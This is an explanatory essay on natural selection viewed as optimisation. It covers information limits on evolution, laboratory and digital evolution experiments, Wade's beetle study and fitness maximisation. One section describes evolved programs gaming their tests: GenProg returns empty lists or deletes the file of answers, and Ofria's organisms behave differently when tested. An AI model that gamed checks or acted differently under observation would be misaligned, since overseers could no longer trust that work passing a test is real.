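The weasel program has a fixed target, which Dawkins acknowledged in the same book makes it misleading. It scores "MEQHINKS" above gibberish because it already contains the finished phrase, whereas natural selection has no distant goal and depends only on how well organisms survive and reproduce at the time. Dawkins therefore offered a second program, in which a person breeds branching stick figures by picking a favourite in each generation. This program stores no target, although human taste stands in for survival. The weasel program is a sound demonstration of the arithmetic of keeping partial successes, but it is not evidence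 for the biological claim that living things could have reached their present form by steps that were each useful.

### No free lunch

William Dembski and Robert Marks, who defend intelligent design, use the 1997 "no free lunch" theorem to turn the complaint about the target into a general argument. The theorem implies that if you know nothing about which candidates are good, no search method beats any other on average. Suppose there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. Whatever you find out about two of them, the third is good in exactly half of the problems that fit your findings, so it doesn't matter where you look first.

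A search that beats blind guessing must therefore have had help, and Dembski and Marks measure the help as "active information":

active information = log₂(q / p)

The information that assists a search can be measured as log₂(q/p), where p is the chance that the search succeeds without help and q is the chance that it succeeds with help. A bank card's owner, who knows its four-digit PIN, has 13.3 bits of this information. The measure's proponents illustrate how much feedback can help by imagining a search that is told after every guess exactly which characters are right. It could recover every text in a library of any size with 26 guesses, by proposing a library full of As, then one full of Bs, and so on. They add that looking for a good search is itself a harder search, so the information must have come from further back, and they end their presentation with the opening of Genesis.

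They are right about the weasel program, since Dawkins typed in the target phrase. The argument fails when they extend it to nature, because the theorem averages over every possible way of assigning fitness to genomes, treating all of them as equally likely. In nearly all of these assignments, a genome's fitness has nothing to do with the fitness of a genome one letter away. If you shuffled the weasel program's scores, you couldn't use the best string's score to predict those of its 728 one-letter neighbours, and breeding from it would be no better than guessing.

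In real environments, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. A wing that is 1% longer gives nearly the same lift, and many enzymes still work after a small change. A genome one step from a good one is therefore much more likely to be good than a genome picked at random. Selection depends on this regularity, which comes from ordinary physics and chemistry.

Dembski and Marks are also nearly right that the information has to come from somewhere. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, treats selection as a version of Maxwell's demon that moves information from the environment into the genome, and argues that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them. But an environment can supply information without anyone having put it there for that purpose. One can still ask why the world has regular laws at all,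 but a theory of evolution doesn't have to answer that question.

### Every step has to survive

Even in a regular world, selection can't produce every design, because it can only build on existing variants, each of which has to do well enough to be passed on. People often doubt that complicated organs could arise this way, because many stop working if you remove one part.

In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky describes how genes can come to depend on each other. Gene A is slightly useful alone and spreads until every member of the population has it. Gene B is useful only alongside A, but A is now always there, so B spreads too. Then a new version of A arises that works better but relies on B. From then on, removing either gene breaks the system, although every step was an improvement when it happened.

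Yudkowsky's example is DNA and the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins. Neither is useful alone, because DNA needs something to read it and the ribosome needs instructions. RNA can both store information and act as a chemical tool, though it does each job less well, so he thinks it almost certainly came before the other two. Selection can't explain the first replicator, because it acts only on things that already copy themselves. Yudkowsky attributes that replicator to accident. It copied itself badly, but it only had to arise once. He writes that "the wonder of evolution is that it works at all", and he thinks people miss this when they praise evolution as a brilliant designer.

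The human retina shows a limit of natural selection. Its light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that carry their signals, so the nerves have to pass through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other animals have evolved retinas the right way round, but no single mutation could turn ours round and rewire it at the same time, and an animal with only half of the change would be blind. An engineer can tolerate a design that doesn't work yet, but selection would need both halves at once. At the mammalian rate of about one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, a change that needs two particular errors at once would occur at most about once in 10¹⁶ births.

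A population stuck like this is usually said to be on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) shows that selection does not always reach the nearest peak quickly, though biologists have tended to assume it does. When the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, the path upwards can be too long for any population to finish in a feasible time. This can happen even when no step requires crossing a valley, where two changes would each do harm alone but help together.

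### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane tried to work out how fast natural selection could go. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die or fail to reproduce. The number of these "selective deaths" hardly depends on the strength of selection.

In the simplest case, a fraction s(1 − p) of the population dies in each generation for lack of the variant, while the variant's share, p, rises by sp(1 − p). Each small rise in p therefore requires deaths equal to that rise divided by p, as a fraction of the population. The strength of selection, s, cancels out because stronger selection kills more individuals in each generation but finishes sooner. Adding up the deaths from a starting share p₀ gives ln(1/p₀) times the population, or 6.9 times the population for a variant that starts at 0.1%. Haldane took 30 times the population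 as a typical figure, since many useful variants start much rarer and most animals carry two copies of each gene. If selective deaths take 10% of each generation, one replacement takes 30/0.1 = 300 generations.

The creationist writer Walter ReMine used this figure to argue that apes and humans could not share an ancestor. According to TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121*, he calculated that ten million years would allow only 1,667 replacements. TalkOrigins answers that Haldane's method contradicted his own assumption of a constant population size, and that he wrongly assumed that two replacements would take twice as long as one. *Natural selection and gene substitution* defends the cost against a similar complaint by the mathematician William Feller, and finds that it makes sense if you count proportions of genes instead of numbers. This defence works for the cost of a single replacement but not for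 the limit of one per 300 generations, because an animal that dies for lack of one good variant may lack several others too, and its death then counts towards replacing all of them.

Haldane's limit also assumes that new variants are available. Nunney tested the limit with simulations in *The cost of natural selection revisited* (2003) and recommends linking small populations of threatened species into large ones where possible, because a large population may be able to adapt when small, isolated ones can't.

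### From deaths to bits

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura connected the cost to genetic information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined this information as minus the logarithm of the probability of getting the same result by chance. Yudkowsky proposed almost exactly the same measure for optimisation power in 2008.

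A variant with a share p₀ of the population has a chance p₀ of taking over by luck alone, so selection that makes its takeover certain contributes log₂(1/p₀) bits. Haldane's cost of selection, the total number of selective deaths divided by the population size, is ln(1/p₀) for the same takeover. These are the same quantity in different units, so in this simple case the selective deaths in each generation limit how many bits it can gain. If 10% of each generation dies selectively, the limit is 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.14 bits. Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation for a population that doubles and then loses half its members to selection.

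Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and restates it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to the original paper. He measures information in visible traits rather than DNA. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. A species that averages N offspring per pair can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, so 16 offspring would allow three bits and four would allow one. This limit applies to all the traits under selection combined.

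In deriving the limit, Worden assumes that an individual's genes fix its chance of having offspring, regardless of its competitors. The limit applies only to long-run averages, so moles whose genes still encoded working eyes might regain them within a few generations. Worden accepts that his mathematics is not rigorous.

He also gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. It would occur by chance in one animal in 10¹², which is too rare to wait for. He supposes instead that it evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which adds 2% to fitness. At each stage, one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance, and these animals need about 130 generations to become half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

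### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If offspring are mutated copies of a single parent, the population gains at most about one good position per generation. If offspring mix the genes of two parents, the gain per generation is proportional to √G.

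In a population whose genomes each have 10,000 positions set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. These counts follow a bell curve, so removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions. Selection also removes much of the variation, but sex recombines the survivors' genes into a new spread of offspring, some better than any of their parents, and the next round of selection can raise the average by nearly as much. On MacKay's assumptions, all 10,000 positions would be good in roughly 250 generations.

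Worden objects that MacKay counts good positions rather than measuring information. He has a point about the early stages, when raising the average from 5,000 to 5,040 good positions adds less than half a bit, because random genomes come close to that anyway. But the finished genome is one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so reaching it takes 10,000 bits. Over 250 generations, that is 40 bits per generation, well above Worden's limit.

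His main objection is that contributions to fitness don't simply add. A protein's ability to fold is not the sum of its parts, and if one enzyme in a chain of reactions fails, the whole chain stops. He suggests multiplying the contributions instead, but multiplication alone wouldn't support his limit. If each good position multiplied fitness by 1.01, the same half of the population would die in each generation as under addition, and MacKay's result would be unchanged. The result would change if one wrong part reduced fitness to zero. Some systems work that way, but many traits, such as height, depend on many genes with small and roughly additive effects.

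Worden also says he can't think of any way for sex to make a single good variant spread faster. He is right, but sex lets many variants spread at the same time. If the ten stages of his sense organ didn't depend on each other, all ten could evolve in the 130 generations he allows for one.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Copying errors damage a genome in every generation, so selection also has to preserve the information already there. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information a mammal's genome could maintain.

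He started from a rule that biologists call "one mutation, one death", which says that each harmful mutation causes about one death, however severe it is. A mutation that kills its carrier at once disappears with that carrier, while one that raises the risk of death by only 0.01% spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them. He assumed that selection in mammals provides about one bit per generation, and argued that it could offset only about one new harmful mutation per birth. With one copying error per 100 million letters, that would protect about 100 million letters of DNA, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter. This is about a thirtieth of the human genome.

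Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, but its output didn't match. A reader, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could keep scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At the mammalian rate, this would be about 10¹⁶ letters, far more than the three billion in the human genome.

LessWrong's summary of the discussion explains the mistake. Removing a mutation may take one death, but the same death can remove many others. Suppose mating is random and animals carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of about 100. If the half with the most mutations dies, the average falls by about 80, so selection can offset 80 new mutations per birth instead of one. The inverse-square rule is an upper extreme because it assumes that selection always removes exactly the worst half, which real selection doesn't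 do.

In the same discussion, Aaronson first argued that a few selected bits could interact with random ones to produce a genome in which nearly every letter mattered. He then accepted that this didn't answer an argument about copying errors, which he illustrated with a row of bits that should all be 0. At each step you can correct one bit, then two random bits flip. If a quarter of the bits are wrong, the flips add one error on average and you remove one, so you can never keep more than three-quarters of the row correct. A population whose mutations outpace selection would lose information in the same way. He noted that an error-correcting code, which stores data with enough redundancy to repair damage, could in principle avoid this, but he doubted that evolution had found one.

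Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation in a warning at the top of his post. He kept the more general belief that evolution has limits of this kind, on the grounds that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. Most human DNA may also do nothing useful. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, says that the majority of it seems to be junk, an idea that grew out of the observation that genome size doesn't match how complex a species appears to be. The 25-megabyte argument doesn't support that conclusion, which comes from studying genomes.

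### Weak selection on many genes

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit on how fast selection can add information to a genome. They define information by comparing the possible results of evolution with and without selection. If selection fixes n letters of DNA and leaves the rest to chance, the genome has gained 2n bits. If it only makes some letters a little more likely, the gain is a fraction of a bit for each.

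The most that a population of size N can gain in one generation is

k × N × C

where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is a measure, in bits, of how much fitness varies within the population. If half the population reproduces equally and the other half not at all, C is one bit.

Kimura and Worden had in effect concluded that the limit was C itself. Hledík and colleagues trace the difference to the assumption that chance plays no part in evolution. In a finite population, chance determines which individuals become parents, and a small bias in each draw can add up to a large change in the eventual result. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a new variant. If only that member reproduces, the variant takes over at once, and both the gain and the cost are 6.6 bits. Most of that cost comes from the speed of the takeover. A weak advantage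 makes a takeover only slightly more likely, but it can gain up to 100 bits for each bit of cost.

Kimura's and Worden's figures are therefore not general limits, though they are about right for strong selection on one variant at a time. The new limit is very loose under strong selection. For a population of 10,000 with C at a modest 0.03 bits, it allows 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues don't think this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

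They also tested how much information selection can maintain by simulating 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, all under weak selection, with sex and mutation. The population maintained 88 bits with a fitness variation of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each position held at most a small fraction of a bit, and on average only about two-thirds of the positions were in the good state, but together they moved the trait far from the value expected by chance.

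Earlier work put the limit on how much information selection can maintain at roughly one divided by the mutation rate. For mammals, that would be Yudkowsky's figure of 100 million letters. Hledík and colleagues conclude that a limit of this kind still matters for asexual populations, which don't mix their genes, but that sexual populations can exceed it. Nobody has yet proved a general limit on how much information can be maintained for a given amount of selection.

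## What selection has produced in experiments

Biologists have watched selection work on bacteria, beetles and molecules outside cells, and engineers have used it to design programs, circuits and antennas. People always build the setup and usually choose the test that the variants have to pass. They don't choose how the variants pass it, and the methods that emerge have often surprised them.

### Proteins from a random library

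A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds of them. Keefe and Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with 80 amino acids in random order, to find out how rare useful chains are (*Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, 2001). They looked for any that bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy.

Each protein stayed attached to the strand of RNA that encoded it. Keefe and Szostak ran the mixture through a column that held ATP, and most of the proteins washed through. They collected the few that stuck, copied the attached RNA, made new proteins from the copies and ran those through the column again. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that after eight rounds 6.2% of the proteins stuck. These included four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to each other or to any protein in the databases.

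Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ can do this, so a success corresponds to 36.5 bits. (Four in six trillion is only one in 1.5 trillion, so the estimate presumably allows for working proteins lost along the way.) Going from one in 10¹¹ to 6.2% is a six-billion-fold enrichment. Over eight rounds, each wash on average only had to keep the binders about 17 times as well as it kept the rest.

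Up to this point, selection had mostly sorted what was already in the mixture. Keefe and Szostak then introduced copying errors and selected again, so that improvements could build on each other. The share that bound ATP rose to 34%, and the strongest binder held ATP at least a thousand times more tightly than it held other molecules of the same family.

Proteins that bind ATP may be rarer than one in 10¹¹. Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help bind ATP, so they might not have bound it without the RNA. The figure also applies only to binding ATP, and proteins that do other jobs could be much more common or much rarer.

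If one chain of 80 amino acids in 10¹¹ works, a random sample of six trillion will almost certainly contain some that do, however many other chains exist. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of that length, and *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes even a library of 10¹³ as "an extremely sparse sampling".

The column tested for little except binding. Researchers couldn't study the structure of one of the improved proteins because it hardly dissolved. *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability*, by Chaput and Szostak, describes the remedy, which was to select again under harsher conditions that favoured proteins with a more stable fold.

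Newer methods run the whole cycle inside living cells. In *An orthogonal T7 replisome for continuous hypermutation and accelerated evolution in E. coli*, Diercks, Sondermann and colleagues (2025) gave bacteria a second set of copying machinery, taken from a virus, which copies only one small ring of DNA. It makes about 100,000 times as many errors as the cell's own machinery, enough to cause nearly 80 errors at every division if it copied the bacterium's main genome too. The team put the gene for an antibiotic-destroying enzyme on the ring and exposed the bacteria to antibiotics that the original enzyme broke down poorly. In less than a week, mutations the team had not chosen produced versions of the enzyme that let the bacteria survive up to 5,000 times as much antibiotic.

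### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, into twelve flasks. Every day since, apart from a few interruptions, someone has moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample. Because the bacteria survive freezing, the researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete against its descendants.

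The researchers in this experiment chose the food, temperature and timetable, but they don't choose which bacteria survive. Whichever bacteria grow best under those conditions take over. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that the improvement had slowed but followed a curve with no upper limit.

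The broth also contains citrate, included as a standard ingredient rather than as food. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began feeding on it, and its flask turned cloudy because it held several times as many bacteria.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, tested whether the ability to use citrate needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or depended on an earlier mutation that made the ability easier to evolve. They restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in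 the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations did produce some. They concluded that the earlier mutation had appeared by generation 20,000, long before the ability itself.

In 2012, Blount and colleagues traced the final step to a copying error that had duplicated a stretch of DNA. The second copy of a gene for bringing citrate into the cell landed next to a switch that stays on when oxygen is present. The first cells to use citrate did so poorly, and later mutations made them better at it.

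Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, objected that the wait of 31,500 generations depended heavily on the experimental setup. They kept bacteria for longer in conditions where citrate was the main remaining food, and citrate users evolved 46 times, sometimes within about a dozen generations. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that has just begun to use citrate gets only a few hours before the next transfer, so a weak version of the ability helps it little. This is a fair point about how rare the ability is in general, but the replays used the original conditions, or something close to them, and under those conditions the population's history did change the odds.

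Lenski handed the populations over to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022, and they passed 80,000 generations in 2024. So far, only one of the twelve populations is known to have produced citrate users.

### Logic functions in digital organisms

Bacteria leave few traces of how each step in their evolution came about. Lenski, the computer scientist Charles Ofria, the philosopher Robert Pennock and the physicist Christoph Adami ran an experiment that recorded every step. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space and processing time.

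The first program could copy itself and do nothing else. The team gave extra processing time to any program that read in numbers and output the result of one of nine logic functions. The reward ranged from doubling a program's speed for the easiest functions to multiplying it by 32 for the hardest, called EQU. EQU compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic operation in Avida's instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so a program has to build EQU by combining several NANDs. The shortest known way to do this takes 19 instructions. With 26 kinds of instruction, the chance of hitting that one sequence at random is about one in 10²⁷, or 89 bits. This overstates the difficulty, since many longer programs also compute EQU.

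EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions, and in none of the 50 that were rewarded only for EQU. If the rewards for simpler functions had made no difference, the chance of all 23 successes falling in the first group would be about one in 230 million. This is direct evidence for the usual explanation that complex features arise because selection keeps partial successes and builds on them.

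No single simple function was essential. When the team stopped rewarding particular ones, EQU still evolved by way of others. Some of the mutations on the path to EQU were harmful when they appeared. A harmful variant can survive for a few generations, which is occasionally long enough for a second mutation to build on it. Selection can therefore get a population through a small drop in fitness without any planning.

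People chose much of the setup, including the nine functions and the larger rewards for harder ones. A defender of intelligent design could fairly object that people designed the steps leading to the hardest function. Unlike Dawkins's weasel program, though, Avida doesn't compare programs with a stored solution. It checks only their output, and the successful populations arrived at different solutions. The experiment shows what selection can do when intermediate steps are rewarded, but not how often that happens in nature.

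### A circuit and an antenna

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used selection to design an electronic circuit, which he describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Thompson used a chip made up of small cells whose functions and connections can be changed by loading a string of bits. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which takes 1,800 bits to set up.

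The task is awkward because the chip's parts react in billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the low tone lasts a thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson didn't provide one. He started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, fed it the tones and scored how much its responses differed. He then bred the next 50 from the higher-scoring strings. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

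To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson then held its cells at a fixed value one at a time, and found that only about a third of the 100 mattered. A few of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them fixed. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or some other physical side effect. Chip designers try to suppress such effects so that each part behaves as a clean on-off switch, but selection kept whatever worked on that piece of silicon, including circuits that relied on them.

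The drawback was that the circuit worked properly only over a range of about 10°C, roughly what the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, it did worse, although about 100 more generations fixed this. The circuit was reliable in the conditions where it had been tested, which were limited to one patch of one chip in one laboratory.

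Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden used a similar process, run inside a computer, to design a small antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5, a mission of three miniature satellites. Their program evolved instructions for bending and branching a wire, and scored each shape by simulating how it would send and receive radio signals. The winning antennas look like bent paper clips. In tests, a pair of the first evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design. When the planned orbit changed, the engineers changed the requirements and had a new design within about a month. The satellites flew with it in 2006.

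The antenna is more famous than Thompson's circuit, but it is a weaker example of steering without cognition because its simulation is a world model. The program used the simulation to predict how each wire would perform before anyone built one, and chose between wires on that basis. In Wentworth's terms, this was a search in the map, one that people had carefully made. Thompson's search had no map, which is how it came to use effects that he wouldn't have thought to include in one.

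### Passing the test and missing the point

Thompson got the circuit he wanted, one that could tell two tones apart, but other researchers have got results that scored well and were useless. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of stories from people who work with simulated evolution.

In the early 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks. He scored them by how fast they moved, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for a moment without legs.

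The GenProg system repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Its makers gave it a broken sorting program and a test that checked whether the items in the output were in order. GenProg found a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no items to be out of order. In another task, the test compared a program's output with the correct answers in a file. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison showed no difference.

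Ofria wanted to see how digital organisms would evolve if they couldn't get any faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation appeared, he ran the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate started to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which differed from the usual ones, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the normal environment. Ofria changed the test's inputs to resemble those of the normal environment. The organisms soon evolved to use their faster copying only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed.

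Ofria's filter removed every fast mutant that showed its speed in the test, so the only fast mutants left to breed were those that happened not to show it. These organisms could be said to have played dead, but they did so without knowing about the test, understanding what it was for or wanting to get past it, as a person would need to.

Selection finds these shortcuts because they are more likely to arise by chance than the intended results. The Outcome Pump produced the explosion in the burning building for the same reason. A few edits can make a program return an empty list, but making a broken program sort properly takes many more, so a random search finds the empty list first. The actual odds are usually unknown, but a laboratory experiment with bacteria gives some idea of them.

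In *Selection of a de novo gene that can promote survival*, researchers gave *E. coli* about 100 million random genes, one to a cell, encoding proteins of up to about 50 amino acids. They then had the cells produce a toxin that stops them growing, and looked for a protein that could make it harmless. They found one, which led the cell's own machinery to break the toxin down. About 2,000 other genes also let the cells grow, most of them probably by weakening the switch that the researchers had used to produce the toxin. Making less toxin helps a cell as much as destroying it. In this library, one gene in 50,000 (15.6 bits) let the cells grow, but only one in 100 million (26.6 bits) made the toxin harmless.

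These examples don't show how often selection finds a shortcut. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so people were unlikely to send in runs where the creatures walked as intended.

### Wade's flour beetles

Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes how some biologists before 1966, among them Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid eating all their prey. They reasoned that groups which showed restraint would outlast groups which didn't. But when some foxes breed less, the rabbits they leave uneaten also feed the cubs of foxes that show no restraint, and there are more of those cubs every year.

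Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mainly to others who also show it. The condition is

C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. If holding back costs 3% and brings the neighbours 30%, their relatedness has to be more than 0.1. The essay cites a simulation in which restraint costs 3%, groups have 25 members, and a group where everyone cooperates does twice as well as a group where nobody does. With migrants from other groups replacing one death in five, both types survive. If the groups have 50 members, or the cost is 6%, the selfish type takes over completely.

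Such conditions are rare in nature, so the biologist Michael Wade created them in the laboratory. In *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he kept flour beetles in separate populations, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days, he counted the beetles and chose which populations would found the next ones. In one treatment he favoured the largest populations and in another the smallest. In a control treatment, every population founded one successor, so there was no selection between groups. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

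Yudkowsky writes in the essay that the small populations stayed small because "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". He repeats this in the post about the Outcome Pump, as an example of a process satisfying a request in a way that nobody who made it would have considered. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked the result up while writing *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024) and couldn't find it. In Wade's table, adults in the low-selected populations ate fewer eggs and larvae than the controls, and about as many as adults in the high-selected populations. Carlsmith also found nothing about females, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had a different paper in mind. Wade published more on these beetles in 1977 and 1979, but Yudkowsky's essay cites only the 1976 paper.

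The table gives averages over all the populations in a treatment, and these are misleading. On average, the low-selected beetles matched or exceeded the controls on everything Wade measured that should make a population grow, but their numbers were much lower. Wade explained that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". The low-selected populations differed significantly from each other on five of the nine traits. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs.

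An invented example shows how the average can hide this. Suppose control beetles eat ten eggs each. One of three low-selected populations stays small because its members eat 16 eggs each. Members of the other two eat only five but develop slowly. The average across the three populations is 8.7, which is below the control even though cannibalism keeps one of them small.

Carlsmith read the table correctly, and Yudkowsky is partly right about the beetles. Cannibalism increased in some populations, but it was not the general response. The 1976 paper doesn't support the claim that the beetles ate mainly females. If some of the low-selected populations had done so, the sex ratio should have varied between them, but in Wade's records it doesn't seem to have varied much.

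Selection could easily act through cannibalism because flour beetles are already cannibals. Flinn and Campbell found that over four days larvae of the same species ate about twelve eggs each, adult females seven and adult males two. Giray, Luyten, MacPherson and Stevens (2001) report that in a related species, inbred strains with high and low rates of cannibalism have remained different for more than twenty years without further selection, and that cannibalism dramatically affects population size. Selection therefore had heritable differences to work with from the start. Selection also commonly reaches the same result in several ways. In *How to run far*, Garland, Kelly and colleagues (2010) looked for this in mice after 43 generations of breeding for wheel running. They found more than one solution, and males and females responded differently.

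Some populations stayed small because their members laid fewer eggs, which is roughly what Wynne-Edwards expected of predators. These populations fit least well with Yudkowsky's account of the experiment, in which biologists expected restraint and got infanticide. Laying fewer eggs may not be restraint, though, since beetles in poor health also do it, and Wade's method would have favoured a population of sickly beetles just as strongly.

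## Whether natural selection aims at anything, and how much was luck

Michael Wade chose the target of selection in his beetle experiments. Nobody chooses one in nature, so if natural selection steers, we have to work out what it steers towards. The usual answer is fitness, the expected number of offspring. Textbooks on animal behaviour often state that selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that this is true in general.

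In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four claims that people could be making when they say natural selection maximises fitness. The claim can be about the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual, and about the equilibrium a population reaches or the direction in which it changes. Birch argues in *Fitness Maximization* (2017) that none of the four claims implies any other.

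### Average fitness can fall

Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each one cooperates or defects, as its single parent did. If both cooperate, each has three offspring. If both defect, each has one. If only one defects, it has five and the cooperator has none.

If a share d of the population defects, cooperators average 3(1 − d) offspring and defectors average 5 − 4d. Defectors always have more, so they spread. But the population average is 3 − d − d², which falls from 3 to 1 as d rises from 0 to 1.

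| Generation | Share of defectors | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 42% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 1.70 |
| 13 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Selection can drive a population to extinction by favouring defectors over cooperators at every stage. If half of all the young die before they breed, a population of cooperators still grows by half in each generation, while a population of defectors shrinks by half. A million defectors would die out in about 20 generations.

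Average fitness rises reliably in some simple models. Birch lists the conditions: fitness depends on one gene, mating is random, the variants differ only in survival, and a variant's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that average fitness can fall when fitness depends on just two genes, even if the animals don't affect each other. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped a parent may do harm in a new combination.

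### What Fisher's theorem says

The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. It states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Genetic variance here means the part of the variance that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. Fisher later constructed an example in which average fitness falls, although the theorem seems to rule this out because a variance can't be negative.

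In 1972 George Price, whose equation splits evolutionary change into selection and imperfect copying, argued that Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers only part of the change in fitness. That part is the change that would have occurred if the average effect of each gene had stayed the same.

The cooperators and defectors show the difference. When they are equally common, cooperators have 1.5 offspring on average and defectors have 3, so the population's average is 2.25 and its variance is 0.5625. A generation later, two-thirds of the animals are defectors. If each type still had as many offspring as before, the average would rise by 0.25 to 2.5. This rise equals the variance divided by the original average, as this version of the theorem requires. But both types have fewer offspring when defectors are more common, so the actual average is 1.89. The theorem correctly gives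 the rise of 0.25 but leaves out the larger fall of 0.61 caused by the increase in defectors.

Birch doesn't think the 0.25 is even the part that selection is responsible for, because selection also produced the extra defectors who caused the fall. Price and, later, the philosopher Samir Okasha suggested describing the 0.25 as the effect of selection in a constant environment, counting the mix of genes in the population as part of the environment. Birch replies that selection can't act without changing that mix, so in cases like this one nothing fits that description. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen takes a kinder view in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, arguing that Fisher had a robust and simple intuition but explained it poorly.

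In "Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem", a chapter of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha concludes that Fisher's theorem supports only a weak sense in which selection optimises. A population's average fitness rises under particular conditions, and even then not usually by the steepest route, so Okasha thinks it misleading to compare selection to a goal-directed choice.

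### The best that each animal can do

A defector surrounded by defectors has one offspring but would have none if it cooperated. So although the population does badly, each member does the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It suggests a second candidate for what selection maximises, which is each individual's own fitness.

This candidate has to take relatives into account to explain sterile worker ants. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives' offspring as well as on its own, weighted by how closely each relative is related to it. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more, it loses 1 and gains half of 3, so its inclusive fitness rises by 0.5.

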